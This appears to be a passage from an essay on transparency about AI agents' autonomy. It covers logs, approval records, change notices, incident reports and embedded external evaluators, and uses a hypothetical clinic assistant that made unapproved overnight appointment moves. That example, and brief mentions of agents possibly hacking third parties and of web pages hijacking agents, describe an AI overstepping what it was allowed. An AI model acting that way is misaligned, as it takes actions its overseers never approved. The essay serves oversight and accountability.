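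Anyone who runs this test needs a control group that gets no message. People who give extreme answers to a survey tend to give more moderate ones the next time, even if they have learned nothing new. The first group's estimate would therefore drift down and the second's would drift up, as if a correction had worked. The company should also ask again a month later, because corrections wear off. It should ask staff to predict what the assistant will do tonight as well, because they could repeat a percentage they were told without believing it.

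The overall figure can be misleading. If a receptionist approved all 800 messages the assistant sent, and nobody approved the 200 moves it made overnight, then 20% of its actions lacked approval, but 100% of the moves did.

### Logs and approval records

Operators can correct beliefs about what an assistant did most directly by letting staff look it up in a log. At the clinic, a useful log entry for one of the eleven moves would give the time, what started the job, the old and new appointments, the instruction the model was following, the software version and the name of anyone who approved the change. Staff could then easily check most of their five explanations. The software around the model has to write the log, because an account written by the assistant would only be another self-description.

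Operators need to keep approval records more carefully than they usually do. If the office manager clicked once to accept eleven moves, eleven entries reading "approved" would suggest far more supervision than took place. Most of Anthropic's paid testers accepted a dangerous command, and their record would also have been full of approvals. It would help to record whether the person opened the details and how many actions the click covered.

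Logs also go unread. A clinic with 200 moves a month needs a short list each morning of the changes nobody asked for or approved, with a way to look up the full record. The clinic can share nightly counts with other clinics, but not entries that name patients.

### How much detail to give

More detail doesn't always make people more trusting. The best-known experiment on this began with a dispute in a university class, where students had noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor said he would adjust the grades statistically, which calmed them. When he then showed them the original and adjusted grades, they were upset again.

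Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), tested this pattern on 103 learners in an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for how harsh and how accurate the graders were. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to one of three levels of explanation:

- *Low*: the grade, with a sentence saying that it came from their peers.
- *Medium*: the grade, with a paragraph on how the algorithm corrected for bias and accuracy.
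- *High*: the same paragraph, plus the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Learners then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade much lower than the learner expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
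| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than satisfied ones at the low and high levels, but about as much at the medium level. Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restored trust and that details of the outcome then eroded it. The details may have confused learners, since they rated their understanding lower at the high level than at the medium one. The details may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing grade.

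The study had only 103 people across six cells. Kizilcec also compared disappointed learners with satisfied ones at each level, but didn't test whether disappointed learners differed between levels. So the rise and fall along the top row is less certain than it seems from the summary.

The larger problem is that the experiment measured trust. The medium explanation described the algorithm as a way of making grades fairer, so it was partly a reassurance. A learner who saw the individual grades might have lost trust because she was confused or because she had spotted a bad adjustment, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases. An operator who cited the experiment as a reason to withhold detail would be assuming that people should have kept the trust they lost.

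Explanations can also improve people's understanding of a system without changing their trust in it. In a later online experiment, researchers gave 199 participants different explanations of an algorithm that made university admissions decisions and tested how well they understood it. Interactive explanations and explanations that showed the algorithm's inner workings both improved understanding. The interactive ones worked better but took more time. Neither the type of explanation nor how well participants understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions. The explanations made participants' beliefs about the algorithm more accurate, but a survey that measured only trust would not have shown this benefit.

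For the clinic, this suggests starting with a short account of what triggered the moves, with the full log one click away.

### Figures on unsupervised work

Operators can use logs to correct beliefs about particular nights and published figures to correct beliefs about what a system usually does, but the effect of publishing depends on which figure they pick. Anthropic reports that its coding agent typically runs for 45 seconds and that its longest runs last over 45 minutes. Both figures are accurate, but the first would encourage people to see the agent as a tool that rarely acts alone, while the second would encourage the opposite view. One run in a thousand lasts at least as long as the second figure, so someone who starts 50 runs a day will see one about every 20 working days.

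A community that depends on an AI system also needs to know how long the system's changes stand before a person sees them, which running time doesn't measure. The clinic's assistant could have moved eleven appointments in 40 seconds, but if it finished at 11 p.m. and the receptionist arrived at 8 a.m., the changes stood for nine hours before anyone saw them. Better figures for the clinic would be how many changes the assistant makes before a person looks, how much time passes before then, and how many of the changes staff can still undo.

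A company could commit in advance to publishing the same set of figures on the same date each quarter, whatever they show. This would make it harder to choose whichever figure looks best.

### Dated notices of changes

Figures and logs go out of date when the system changes, and the clinic's nurse suspected a silent update from the start. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts a change as silent unless the company publicly links it to a named version and an effective date. A message saying "we've improved scheduling" wouldn't be enough.

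They sort changes by where they happen:

| Layer | Examples | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, or compressing the model so that it runs more cheaply | The model starts choosing different patients to move |
| System | New instructions, filters, tools or routing between models | The assistant gets permission to make moves it could previously only suggest |
| Surface | Differences between a chatbot and the version other software uses, or a switch of model mid-session | The chat window and the overnight job run on different versions |

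The change in permission would affect the assistant's autonomy most, without altering the model. Abraham and Bucknall say that current AI rules mostly concern the model layer.

One paper scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions about what the companies disclose. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Eight of the nine kept public release notes, but these mostly covered new models and prices. Only three companies documented changes in the behavior of existing versions (the paper's text gives four in one place), and only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

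An AI system can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a service for developers disclosed which dated version was running the chatbot.

Abraham and Bucknall also tried to trace each company's latest safety evaluation to the system customers were using. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one the company had tested. Such confirmation is at least technically possible in some settings. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can check later that nothing has changed.

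One person assigned the scores, although a co-author then checked the evidence behind each one. The researchers could see only public documents and ordinary responses from the services, so a low score means outsiders can't track a company's changes, not that the company makes many.

One proposal has three triggers for disclosure. A large change in what a system can do or refuses to do would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as its instructions or tools, would require a dated log entry, even if no one had noticed an effect.

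The component trigger is the most useful one for beliefs about autonomy. It would cover the clinic's change in permissions, and it might have helped with the idle-session bug in Claude Code. Anthropic didn't know about the bug's effect, but it could have announced its March 26 change to how idle sessions worked, and users could have compared their results before and after that date.

A drawback of notices is that people will blame whatever changed last, as many did with the air traffic tool SMART. Operators can partly guard against this by stating which behavior a change could affect, and they can do more by publishing nightly counts from before and after the change.

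### Incident reports that admit gaps

When something goes wrong, the operator usually has to speak before it knows the cause. It can still separate what it has established from what it hasn't, so that readers can judge how far to rely on its statement. In a notice about two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) also addressed a separate worry, that AI agents might have hacked third parties during its tests. METR said it had done an "initial scan", currently had no evidence of such hacking, and would publish a more detailed update later.

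A report should also describe how thorough the search was. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the clinic's assistant also made unrequested moves at other clinics. If the company's search would find such moves nine times in ten, finding none lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would find them only twice in ten, the chance is still about 8%. The company could truthfully say "We found no evidence" in either case. A search can also leave out records, as Anthropic's first review of its hacking incidents did.

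For the clinic, a good first notice might read: "The nightly job moved eleven appointments on Monday. Nobody at the clinic asked for these changes. We don't yet know whether a misread date caused this or whether other clinics are affected. We have switched off overnight moves and will write again on Thursday." The staff could act on this at once, even without an explanation. The main risk is that the company doesn't write on Thursday.

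### A channel for users' evidence

Users see conditions that the operator's own tests miss, as the complaints about Claude Code showed. A complaint box loses much of this knowledge, because a complaint like "the assistant is acting strangely" gives an engineer nothing to look up. A better form would automatically attach the log entry and ask what the person expected to happen. It would also collect reports from clinics where nothing odd happened. The operator could then publish what it found in each case, including those where the staff were wrong.

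The company controls the reporting channel, so it can ignore reports or keep the pattern to itself. Users therefore also need to be able to run tests and share results independently, but contracts can prevent this. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample either ban benchmarking or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it. Even Cohere, which had the highest score relative to the questions that applied to it, prohibits benchmarking in its terms. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. Such a rule might not protect a clinic's staff unless it also covered ordinary customers.

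### Outside evaluators

People outside the company can independently check an operator's disclosures if they have access and may publish unwelcome results. Until recently, the terms for doing so were restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since let evaluators work inside the company. The main argument for this, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally.

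Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out some of the terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and at more length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

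| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove | Information in predefined categories, as judged by Anthropic | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
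| Further limits on publishing | Anthropic says it cannot veto findings | Nothing learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a statement | Which access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

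METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it will act more like a consultant than an auditor.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in September, when he also promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

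Anthropic's terms look better as written, but they produced little public evidence the first time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment also describes a right to remove any non-public information, which is broader than the predefined categories announced in October. METR began work in August, before that announcement, which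 may explain the difference.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Even so, the arrangement has corrected the company on some points. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator that confirms some reassuring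 claims and disputes others is more useful to readers than one that only confirms or only disputes them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. This is a strong argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against reading its reports. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic in those reports, though not yet on anything that would seriously hurt the company.

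None of these evaluations would show the clinic what its assistant does at night. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a related point in a session, saying that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. The clinic's timer and permissions are in that software. A hospital association could hire someone to test the whole product, but its members would first need a contract that allowed such testing.

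### What researchers have tested

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from other subjects or stops short of what people believe.

| Measure | Closest evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and approval records | Kizilcec's grading experiment | Trust in a grading system |
| Figures on unsupervised work | Experiments that described an AI as autonomous or sentient | Perceived autonomy, with no real record to compare it with |
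| Dated notices | Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard | What companies disclose, not what readers conclude |
| Incident reports that admit gaps | The vaccine experiment that showed some people a range | Confidence in a vaccine |
| Channels for users' evidence | The Claude Code complaints | Whether one company found its faults |
| Outside evaluators | Experiments on who denies a rumor | Belief in the rumor, and anxiety |

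Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a dependent community any of these things makes its beliefs about an agent's autonomy more accurate. The telephone survey about names such as "Autopilot" comes fairly close, but it tested marketing names rather than disclosures. On general grounds, the case for logs is the strongest of the six, because a log contains the facts that people are guessing about, but it isn't known whether busy staff would read one.

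### Objections to disclosure

Anthropic says it uses evaluators instead of publishing everything partly because some information would help attackers and partly because some is commercially sensitive. These reasons deserve different treatment. Details of how a malicious web page can take control of an agent are dangerous until the company has fixed the fault, which is a good argument for delaying publication. Anthropic said it removed passages from METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other AI developers, so the public lost that evidence mainly to protect against competitors. A faster race could also be dangerous, but an outsider can't judge how much each removed passage would have contributed to it. The clinic's staff need neither kind of secret to learn when a job ran and who approved it, and the company can show them that record without publishing it.

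Accurate figures can also start rumors. The summary of an AP (2026) story reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks and its wide range of uncertainty. A screenshot of a clinic's log could mislead people more, since "AI made 200 changes nobody approved" would be an accurate caption for 200 harmless moves. The company can reduce the damage by putting the number of errors and the total number of actions on the same line as the alarming figure. It can't prevent all of it, and some of the concern may be justified. Successfully correcting the staff who guessed 5% will make them think the assistant is more autonomous than they had supposed.

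Disclosure can also become advertising. A developer that publishes how long its agent works alone is also telling customers how capable the agent is, and one that invites outside evaluators can mention them when asked about safety. A promotional motive doesn't make the information false. Readers can look for results that reflect badly on the company, and for figures it keeps publishing after they worsen.

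The most serious difficulty for the clinic is that its supplier may not have the facts. The scheduling company rents a model from a developer, perhaps through a hosting company, and any of these companies can make changes without telling its customers. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of the seven hosting companies disclosed how far it had compressed the models it ran. Amazon's service still listed one Claude model for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own. The scheduling company can choose a fixed version where the developer offers one, and use its contract to require notice of changes. It can also log everything its own software does, including the timer, the permissions and each approval. If it still doesn't know whether the model changed in November, it can tell the clinic so and say whom it has asked.
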